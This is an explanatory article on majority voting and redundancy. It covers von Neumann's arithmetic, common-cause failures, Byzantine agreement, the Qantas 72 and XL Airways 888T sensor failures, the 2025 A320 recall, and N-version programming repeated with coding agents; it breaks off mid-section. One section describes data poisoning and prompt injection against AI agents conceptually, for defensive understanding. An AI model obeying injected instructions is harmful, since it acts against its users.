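# Can AI Systems Detect Corrupted or Adversarial Inputs the Way Redundant Engineering Systems Do?

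## How redundant systems catch bad data, and what they assume

In engineering, redundancy means giving a machine several copies of a part when it could run on one, so that it keeps working if a copy breaks. Airliners carry several airspeed probes and flight computers, and spacecraft, railway signalling and nuclear plants also use redundancy. Some copies are spares that sit idle until needed. Others do the same job at the same time, while another part compares their outputs. This comparison also lets the machine detect bad data, because a wrong number stands out when two other copies produce a different one.

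AI models now take in data from sources that nobody controls, such as web pages, incoming email, camera images of public streets and training text that companies collect from the internet. Some of this data is wrong by accident, and some comes from attackers who want the model to make mistakes. One response, borrowed from engineering, is to ask several models, ask one model several times, or consult several documents, and accept the majority answer. Whether this works depends on conditions that engineers and mathematicians worked out between the 1950s and the 1980s, mostly with simple arithmetic. These conditions are easy to overlook when the components are language models instead of relays.

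Here, a channel is one of several parallel routes to an answer, which may be a sensor, a program, a model, or one run of a model. The voter is the part that compares the channels' answers and then picks one or raises an alarm.

### From two channels to three

A voter with two channels can only detect that they disagree. Ships' officers had the same problem with chronometers, the clocks they used to find their longitude. If two chronometers differed, nobody on board could tell which had drifted, hence the old advice to go to sea with one or three. An alarm may be enough for a machine that can safely stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep using some value, so it also needs a way to identify the faulty channel.

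When two channels disagree, a third can usually settle which is right. The mathematics goes back to von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He asked how to build a reliable automaton from parts that sometimes malfunction. One answer was to feed the same information into several identical machines and accept the majority output.

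Suppose that each of three channels gives a wrong answer with probability p, and that one channel being wrong makes it no more likely that another is. The vote goes wrong if at least two channels are wrong. All three are wrong with probability p³. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), since there are three ways to choose the pair. Adding these gives

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If each channel errs once in a hundred times, p = 0.01 and the formula gives 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298. The voted answer is wrong about once in 3,400 times, so tripling the equipment reduces the error rate about 34-fold. Parhami's *New Designs for Voting Networks Based on the Boyer-Moore Majority-Finding Algorithm* treats the figure as an upper bound on the chance that no correct majority forms, because a malfunctioning channel sometimes still delivers the right result.

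Engineers call the three-channel arrangement triple modular redundancy. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) derived the same formula for computers that nobody could repair in service. They warned that voting lowers reliability if each channel is right less than half the time. Their main example was a computer that has to run for as long as its mean time to failure. Under the usual exponential law, a single machine has a 37% chance of doing so. By the formula, triplicating the whole machine and voting once at the end lowers the chance to 31%. Dividing the original computer into 60 modules, triplicating each one and voting after each raises the chance to 95%. So redundancy does little unless the parts are already reliable.

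The 95% figure rests on perfect voters. Von Neumann had already observed that a machine cannot be more reliable than the last part in the line, which here is the voter. If the voter errs with probability ε, independently of the channels, the error of the final output becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If the voter is as unreliable as the channels, each with a 0.01 probability of failure, the system's failure probability is 0.0103, slightly worse than that of a single channel with no voter. Von Neumann replaced the single output line with a large bundle of lines carrying every message, so that no one part decides the result. Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters as well as the channels. Even then, with voting circuits that are 99.9% reliable, their example computer does best at about 1,000 modules, where it has a 98.8% chance of surviving. Beyond that, each further round of voting adds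 more failures than it removes.

### When channels fail together

All of this arithmetic multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. Von Neumann wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he used the simpler assumption for the occasion. Without assuming independence, he could guarantee much less. His general bound on the output error, which also covers input lines that are not meant to agree, is ε + 3p, which is larger than the error of one line.

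Correlated failures can make a triplicated system less reliable than a single channel. For example, three channels might fail only in pairs (A with B, B with C, or A with C), each pair with probability 0.005. Each channel is then wrong 1% of the time, so testing the channels separately would reveal nothing unusual. But the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time, 50% more often than a single channel.

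When several channels fail from one shared cause, the event is called a common-mode failure, or a common-cause failure in much of the safety literature. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The nuclear industry led the way in modelling them, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The most widely used model today, which is also about the simplest possible, splits each channel's failures into a fraction β that affects every channel at once and a remainder that affects channels separately. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a help page for reliability software, gives the example of two disks that hold identical data. Each disk fails at a rate of 0.017 per year, and past records put β at 0.08, because 8 failures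 in 100 came from overheating that disabled both disks. Multiplying these figures gives a rate of 0.00136 per year for both disks failing together, however quickly someone replaces a single failed disk.

The same split shows how shared failures weaken voting. If p is still 0.01 but a tenth of the failures affect all three channels together, the shared part has probability 0.001. Voting can't catch these failures because all three channels agree. The independent part has probability 0.009 per channel, which the voting formula turns into 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³, or about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, so voting reduces the failure probability about 8-fold, compared with 34-fold when all failures are independent.

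Adding channels does not win the difference back. Parhami gives the matching formulas for five and seven channels, and with the same 1% error rate they produce these figures:

| Channels | Chance of a wrong vote, all failures independent | Gain | Chance of a wrong vote, a tenth of failures shared | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 | none |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 34-fold | 0.0012 | 8-fold |
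| 5 | 0.00001 | about 1,000-fold | 0.0010 | just under 10-fold |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | about 29,000-fold | 0.0010 | 10-fold |

When channels share some errors, the error rate levels off at the shared part, 0.001, and the gain cannot exceed 1/β however many channels are added. This matters for AI because running a model seven or even seventy times is cheap, and the extra runs look worthwhile if one goes by the independent column.

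### Channels that may give any answer

The formulas so far use probabilities. Another branch of the theory instead assumes a maximum number of bad channels, f, and calculates how many channels a system needs if the bad ones may output anything.

A system that takes a plain majority vote needs 2f + 1 channels to tolerate f faulty ones, because the remaining f + 1 channels still form a majority (Schneider, 1990, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services*). Tolerating one bad channel therefore takes three channels, and tolerating two takes five. If a failing channel always goes silent instead of outputting a wrong answer, f + 1 channels are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct. Schneider assumes that each failure affects at most one processor, and requires every working channel to receive the same requests and process them in the same order.

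That count assumes that each channel gives one answer to whoever is counting. Often the channels must first exchange values, to agree on a clock time or sensor reading for example, and a faulty channel can then send different values to different neighbours. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after the treacherous generals in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that agreement despite f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 channels. In a later note on the 1980 paper, Lamport recalled that people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

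Their example of three processors shows why that was wrong. Processor C is faulty and reports the value 1 to A and 2 to B. When A and B exchange the values they received, B tells A that C reported 2. Either C sent different values or B misreported what it received, and A cannot tell which. B likewise cannot tell whether C or A is faulty. Further rounds of messages do not help, and the proof holds even for an unlimited number of them.

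Four processors can reach agreement when one is faulty, which three cannot guarantee. Each processor sends its value to the other three, and in a second round each passes on what it received. Each processor then has three reports of every other processor's value, one direct and two relayed, and takes the majority. If the processor that sent the value is working, at most one of the three reports is false, so the majority is correct. If it is faulty, the other three are all working and relay its values accurately, so they have the same three reports and reach the same conclusion, even if that conclusion is only that no majority exists.

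Agreement requires fewer processors if each one can sign its messages so that nobody else can alter them undetected. Comparing the two contradictory values that C signed then shows A and B that C is faulty. Pease and colleagues showed that, with such signatures, the sound processors can agree no matter how many of the others are faulty. But the reports they agree on can still be wrong. To outvote f wrong values, a system still needs f + 1 right ones, for a total of 2f + 1, the figure in Lamport's note.

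Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting works only if all the working processors start from the same input, and each input comes from a single physical device. Connecting every processor to the same wire does not ensure this, because a faulty device can send a marginal signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. An agreement protocol solves that problem, but if the device supplies a meaningless value, the protocol only ensures that every processor uses the same meaningless value. For important inputs, they proposed using several separate input devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system, in addition to several processors.

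### Four assumptions

A vote can correct bad data when four conditions hold. Each case in the following sections tests one or more of them.

1. The channels do not all read the same corrupted source. This is separate from whether the channels themselves work. Three perfect computers that read one broken sensor will agree on a wrong answer, and their unanimity will look like good evidence. Separate sensors help only as far as one event cannot spoil them all, as ice has done to sensors on aircraft.

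2. The channels fail independently. Identical copies of a program share every mistake in it, so copying guards against hardware faults and not against bugs. Having different people write the programs separately does not guarantee independence either, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found by experiment in the 1980s.

3. The channels' answers can be compared. For whole numbers this is trivial, and for measurements it already takes some care. Parhami has two readings agree when they differ by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a reading of 2.010 agrees with 2.020, and 2.020 agrees with 2.022, yet 2.010 and 2.022 disagree. He also shows that a vote taken piece by piece can produce an answer that no channel gave: a bit-by-bit vote over 110, 000, 110, 101 and 001 yields 100.

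4. The voter itself is safe. In hardware this mostly means that the voter is simple. A majority circuit is a handful of gates, far less likely to break than the computers it compares, and a designer who is still worried can triplicate it.

The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together when the outputs are text. Two good summaries of one document may not share a single sentence, and two sound plans may list different steps. A majority circuit cannot detect that such answers agree. Designers can restrict the channels to short answers from a fixed list, which makes comparison easy but loses most of what the model could have contributed. Or they can have another language model judge whether the answers match, but that voter is about as complicated as the channels, probably shares some of their weaknesses, and reads text that an attacker may have influenced.

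### Faults and attackers

Most redundant hardware guards against accidental faults caused by wear, overheating or stray radiation. An attacker acts with a goal, so analyzing attacks requires different mathematics.

To guard against random malfunction, Lamport and colleagues suggested that a processor sign each message by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed power of two. A broken processor would then produce a valid signature only by chance, with a probability of one over the number of possible signatures. But if "a malicious intelligence" is guiding the faulty processor, they wrote, designing the signatures becomes a problem in cryptography. Anyone who has seen one signed message can often recover the secret number by a kind of division, a calculation that a random malfunction would not carry out.

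Voting has the same weakness. If three image classifiers are each wrong on 1% of images, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of ordinary photographs, or one in 3,400. A collection of a million photographs still contains about 300 that the majority gets wrong, and an attacker who finds one of them can submit it repeatedly and succeed every time. A low error rate on ordinary data shows that the channels rarely fail together in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence of whether an attacker could reach an input that makes them fail together, or of how much effort it would take to find one.

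The counting results hold up better against an attacker. A majority vote among 2f + 1 channels gives the right answer as long as no more than f are bad, however cleverly the bad ones behave. The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the number of bad channels to f. Schneider's condition that one failure affects only one processor is reasonable for a burnt-out chip, but it doesn't hold when an attacker writes a document that every channel reads. That one document corrupts all the channels, which is more than f, however many channels there are. Assessing an AI system that uses voting therefore requires knowing how many channels one attacker can reach at once.

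### Ways of attacking an AI model

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads them. The change to an image may be too faint for a person to see, or it may be a visible sticker on an object. The model itself is working normally. An attack made for one model sometimes also works on another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer between channels is a common-mode failure that an attacker can cause deliberately.

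Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds examples to the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may lower the model's accuracy in general, or it may appear only on a particular kind of input. Every copy of the trained model has the same change, so a vote among copies will be unanimous even on the inputs the attacker targeted.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages from the web or a database, and the model uses them to write its answer. This lets the model draw on material that was never in its training data. But anyone who can publish a page that the search step finds can also supply part of the model's input, and that page may contain falsehoods.

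Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. The text can be a web page, an email, a shared document or a code comment. The attack is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the fetched text as one sequence of words, with no reliable separation between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only read.

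How much harm an injection does depends on what the model can do. With a chatbot, the worst result is usually a bad answer that a person may still question. An agent is a model that acts by calling tools such as email, a browser or a file system. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so one page read early on can influence everything it does afterwards. A voter that compares results afterwards can detect a disagreement, but it can't undo actions the agent may already have taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

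## Aircraft whose redundant sensors misled the flight computers

An airliner's computers rely on measurements of its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Airbus flight computers push the nose down as a stall approaches. A falsely low reading can therefore disable this protection, and a falsely high one can trigger it when no stall is near. Both happened in late 2008, seven weeks apart, on aircraft that each had three angle-of-attack sensors.

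### How flight software chooses a reading

The simplest method is to take the middle value. If three sensors read 2.3°, 2.4° and 50.6°, the average is 18.4°, but the median is 2.4°. One bad sensor, however wrong, cannot move the median outside the range of the other two. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report on Qantas flight 72, taking the median is common, and the Airbus A330 and A340 did so for most of their flight data.

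Taking the median does not remove a broken sensor from the comparison, and that sensor becomes dangerous once another one fails. The A330's computers therefore also checked for lasting disagreement. They compared the three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second, and if one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they ignored that source for the rest of the flight without warning the crew. The one-second delay kept them from rejecting a good sensor because of a momentary glitch.

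In *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, Ali, Babu and John (2025) worked out how much two sensors must disagree to reveal a fault, for a voter with any number of sensors. They assume that a working sensor always reads within some distance δ of the truth. Two working sensors can then differ by up to 2δ, if one reads high and the other low, so only a larger gap proves that at least one of them is faulty.

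Identifying the faulty sensor also requires assuming that at most m sensors can be wrong at the same time without reporting a fault. A sensor that differs by more than 2δ from at least m + 1 others must then be faulty, because at least one of those others is working. With three sensors and m = 1, the voter rejects a sensor that disagrees with both of the others.

Some errors are too small for any such comparison to catch. Suppose one sensor reads 3δ above the truth and the others read δ above the truth. The readings differ by no more than 2δ, and they would be the same if the truth were 2δ higher and every sensor were accurate to within δ. Given at least 2m + 1 sensors that report a healthy status, the voter catches every error larger than 3δ and never rejects a reading within δ of the truth. It may or may not catch errors between δ and 3δ. With only 2m sensors the vote can tie, as with two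 chronometers.

If the sensor in use fails a check, the voter repeats the last good value for a while, because switching between sensors with slightly different readings would make the output less stable. If the fault lasts for a set number of cycles, the voter permanently excludes that sensor and switches to another. One of the 16 requirements is that every value the voter outputs must have passed the checks in the cycle when the sensor measured it. Ali and colleagues wrote the program together with its proof in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Checking this proof takes about 23 seconds on a laptop.

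The proof holds only while the sensors stay within the δ and m that the designer chose. It also assumes that the wiring into the voter works, and it leaves out Byzantine faults.

### XL Airways Germany 888T

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in France with seven people on board. The flight was meant to check the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding its three angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of them and froze in flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

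The aircraft reached 32,000 feet at about 15:03. Sensors 1 and 2 froze between 15:04 and 15:06, according to the accident report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, as quoted by Code7700. They stuck at 4.2° and 3.8° and stayed there until the end of the flight. Those were normal values for cruising flight, so the crew had no reason to notice.

Later, at a fairly low altitude, the crew slowed the aircraft to check its low-speed protection. The protection did not act at the speed they expected, because two of the three sensors could not register the rising angle of attack. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* recounts that the crew kept reducing speed until the aircraft stalled fully. They did not recover, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

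The rule from Ali and colleagues fails on the frozen readings if, for example, δ is 0.5° and the true angle has risen to 9°, which sensor 3 reports correctly. (Both numbers are illustrative, and the A320 ran different software.) Sensors 1 and 2 differ by 0.4°, within the allowed 1°. Sensor 3 differs from them by 4.8° and 5.2°, so the voter rejects the only correct reading. The A320's computers reportedly rejected the correct reading too.

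The two sensors may have frozen a minute or so apart, but this makes no difference, because a frozen sensor reads correctly until the true angle changes. Both readings became wrong only when the aircraft slowed, and by then they already matched.

The redundancy depended on the sensors failing independently, but one wash had put water into two of them. Airbus had foreseen this kind of failure on the larger A330 and A340. The ATSB notes that if two angle-of-attack values deviated in the same way, the software would reject the correct one. Airbus judged a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable". That estimate is reasonable for two sensors that wear out separately, but it doesn't cover one event that damages both.

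The BEA's findings focused on how people wash aircraft and how crews prepare for check flights rather than on the voting software. The report listed the pilots' lack of training and experience in such flights among the contributing factors. Shielding the sensors before a wash removes the shared cause of failure. Adjusting the voting software would have achieved little, because any rule that compares only these three readings has to accept the two that agree.

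### Qantas 72

In the Qantas accident, by contrast, the computers acted on one wrong source although the other two were right. On 7 October 2008 an A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Each of its three angle-of-attack sensors fed a separate air data inertial reference unit, which also supplied airspeed, altitude and attitude. At 04:40:26 UTC unit 1 began sending brief wrong values, or spikes, which it marked as valid air data. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably been attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another.

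The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew began to hear both stall and overspeed warnings. At 04:42:27 the aircraft pitched down to 8.4° below the horizon. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At 04:45:08 the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and lost another 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 05:32.

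A median would have ignored unit 1. Airbus had avoided it for the angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When an aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two on the right can both misread in the same way, and the median would follow them. So the designers were guarding against a common-mode failure. They used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and added other protections:

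- The computers limited how fast the averaged value could change.
- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers set both current readings aside and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a sensor stayed out of line for more than one second, the computers excluded it for the rest of the flight.

When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took one sample of the current average without limiting its change or comparing the three sensors. This was harmless in nearly every case. The computers excluded a sensor if its reading jumped and stayed there or drifted steadily, and a single short spike ended before the 1.2 seconds did. But if a first spike lasted less than a second and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the second spike as valid data.

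Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator. The true angle was 2.3° and the spike was 50.6°, so the average jumped to about 26°. The recorded movement of the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, matched a spike that lasted until about 0.4 seconds after the waiting period ended. One automatic protection added 4° of nose-down elevator and another added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

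The redundant computers could not correct this. Each of the A330's three primary flight computers had two channels that checked each other. Separate teams had programmed the channels from the same specification. The channels ran on unsynchronised clocks, so they read the spike at slightly different moments and disagreed. Computer 1 therefore gave up control of the elevators about two seconds into the first pitch-down. But the other computers applied the same rule to the same data, and computer 2 was in control when the aircraft pitched down again.

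The assumption that the voter was safe was wrong. The voter did what its designers had specified, but the specification had a gap. Ali and colleagues' requirement that every output must have passed its checks rules out this unchecked sample. Trying to prove that the A330 met this requirement would probably have exposed the problem. Airbus used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the system in 1991 and 1992, but none of them found the gap.

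After the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for this type of fault and then redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm. Northrop Grumman, which made the reference units, improved the units' self-tests. The ATSB could not determine what had triggered the fault. It found most potential triggers unlikely, including a software bug and interference from a nearby naval radio station. A high-energy particle striking a chip remained possible, but there was not enough evidence to establish that this had happened.

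Despite this accident, the system usually worked well. The ATSB counted one pitch-down from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The reference units were known to have produced such spikes only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, and two of the three involved the same unit. A rate based on one accident is very uncertain, but even a rate several times higher would be low. The ATSB judged the observed accident rate acceptable under the certification rules for a "hazardous" effect, the level below "catastrophic".

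That safety came partly from limits on how the computers could respond to a bad reading. Below 500 feet, the main stall protection waited for two seconds of high readings before acting. A spike could not last that long, because the computers excluded any sensor that deviated for more than one second. The other protection worked only at high speed with the wheels and flaps up. In Airbus's simulations of a false pitch-down just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of height even if the pilots did nothing.

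These figures describe accidental faults; an attacker who controlled one unit's output could choose the spacing of the spikes.

### Checking one physical quantity against another

All these rules compare sensors that measure the same quantity. Another kind of check uses physics to compare a sensor with instruments that measure something else. In steady level flight, lift equals weight. Lift grows with the square of the airspeed and, below the stall, roughly linearly with the angle of attack. If an aircraft slows by 30% at the same weight and flap setting, the wing must produce about twice as much lift per unit of dynamic pressure (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04), so the angle of attack must rise considerably.

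On flight 888T, such a check would have compared the airspeed with the readings from the two frozen sensors that outvoted sensor 3. Readings that stay near 4° while the aircraft slows down are physically implausible, even if they agree with each other. The check would have missed the fault only if the ice had also distorted the airspeed reading by an amount consistent with the frozen sensors.

On Qantas 72, the aircraft's attitude could have shown that the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. In still air, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of climb, so an aircraft flying level with its nose two or three degrees up cannot have an angle of attack of 50°. The check would have needed attitude data from unit 2 or 3, because unit 1's was also wrong. The captain made a similar comparison. His display was fluctuating, but the standby instruments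 and the first officer's display were steady, and nothing else suggested a stall or an overspeed, so he flew by the steady instruments.

Even a crude plausibility limit can miss bad data if designers apply it at the wrong stage. The A330's computers switched off the main stall protection if the angle of attack they were using left the range from −10° to +30°. The raw spike of 50.6° was far outside that range, but the computers applied the limit after averaging, which had brought the value down to 26°.

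Physical checks also have limits. Estimating the angle of attack from airspeed requires the weight, the flap setting and the vertical acceleration, and gusts disturb the result, so the check needs a much wider tolerance than a comparison between two identical sensors. It can catch a sensor stuck at 4° when the true angle is 12°, but not one that is half a degree off. It also assumes that the instruments do not share a cause of failure, but ice can affect both airspeed probes and angle-of-attack sensors. Cars that combine cameras with laser ranging rely on the same principle.

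### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

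The autopilot stayed on and corrected the aircraft after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the event "likely" happened during a switchover between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces. It is still unclear whether the switchover caused the pitch-down or helped to end it. JetBlue traced the fault to ELAC 2 and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

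Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In an alert to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, Airbus said the weakness was in one type of ELAC running software version L104. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight.

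About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half of the A320 family in operation, which The National (2025) puts at around 11,300. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work by 1 December. Most aircraft were fixed by going back to the previous software version, L103+, which took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation. Airbus told the BBC, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, that the fix refreshes the corrupted value so quickly that it has no time to affect the controls. Both descriptions of the fix can be true if L103+ refreshes that value more often than L104 did.

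Daniels (2026), who has long experience writing such software, finds it odd in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that one flipped bit could move the elevators, since a particle hits only one computer and the others can outvote it. On the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, he and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could find and repair a damaged copy. He guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that the software did not protect with such copies.

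If Daniels is right, none of the four assumptions behind voting failed in the usual sense, because no vote covered the value in question. An aircraft with duplicate computers throughout can still contain a value that is never checked against another, and a routine software update can introduce one. Daniels also suspects that bit flips are common at cruising altitude. If so, most aircraft systems routinely correct them unnoticed, which would be a good record for redundancy, but nobody has published the counts.

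Investigators have confirmed little since. The NTSB's preliminary report, released in January 2026, lists the ELAC software design only as a possible contributing factor, and Daniels wrote in May that Airbus had released nothing further. Airbus told the BBC that it had ruled out every explanation it considered except a bit flip, but a passing particle leaves no trace that could prove this. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still describes the computer's malfunction as a possible contributing factor. It still bans L104 in the affected aircraft but allows later computers that Airbus approves, so airlines no longer have to stay on the older version.

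## Programs written separately from one specification

Copies of one program share its bugs, so in N-version programming several teams each write their own program from the same specification, the document that states what the program must do. The teams work without talking to each other. Their finished programs, called versions, serve as the channels. The versions run side by side on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output.

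Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978. Two-version systems were already in service when John Knight and Nancy Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* in 1986. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed. Both systems could stop safely, so they only needed to detect a disagreement.

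Some advocates also argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would compensate for individual failures. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed to save on testing by running two versions on many inputs and treating agreement as proof that both were right. All these savings depended on the assumption that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input, which nobody had properly tested.

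### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson had students write the programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program was written as part of an imaginary missile defence system. It read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 values, including intermediate results.

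The students received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out mistakes the programs had in common. All 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs, which used fifteen computers intermittently from May to September 1984. Their outputs were checked against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed a test if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

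Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of its tests.

Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions failed independently by using each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, and failures are independent, then no version fails with probability P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). A similar calculation gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. In a million tests, this should happen about 126 times, and chance would seldom change that count by more than 20 or 30. It actually happened 1,255 times, and in two of the tests eight versions failed at once.

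In some pairs, one version failed almost every time the other did. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed every one of those times too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been one third.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others made too. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

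They did not conclude that the method was useless. Having the programs vote in groups of three lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about 18-fold. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have lowered it more than 600-fold, to about one in a million. An engineer who multiplied the individual rates would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

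### The critics

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics complained that the students had worked casually and that 200 tests were too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the programmers' own testing. Their programs were also much more reliable than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. In Kelly's experiment, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, although the inputs may have been deliberately hard.

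The critics also cited a study of six versions at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which only one pair of faults among 82 was identical before acceptance testing. But identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can make the output wrong for the same input. The Los Angeles researchers had not published the failure data needed to test independence. Their specification, at 64 pages compared with six for the launch interceptor, also prescribed some of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

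Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if two of three versions are wrong in different ways, no majority forms, so the system produces no output instead of a wrong one. Knight and Leveson answered that a program that delivers nothing has also failed. That is true of a flight control system, but a railway can turn its signals red when there is no output, so Joseph's distinction matters a good deal there. In this case, though, the distinction didn't support the claim that versions fail independently. Counting the votes again value by value gave identical results, which implies that versions that failed together usually had the same values wrong.

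The best answer to the critics came from a second experiment, in which four universities wrote 20 versions of another program for NASA. A team that included Kelly, one of the critics, analysed the results and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Majority voting among three versions again helped, lowering the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

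For decades, only a few safety-critical fields used this method, because writing three versions of a program cost about three times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, the same number of acceptance tests and another million random inputs. Five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, ran 23 language models between them. Each model tried to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong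 answer in the acceptance tests. The other 48 went on to the main test.

| In one million tests | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Worst version's share of all failures | 51% | 56% |
| Inputs on which several versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
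| Mean failures, voting in threes | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but a typical vote among three agent programs was worse than one among three student programs. This is because the agents mostly made the same mistake, while the students made a variety of mistakes.

That mistake affected two of the 15 conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie nearly in a line. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. A program that uses the first circle will wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

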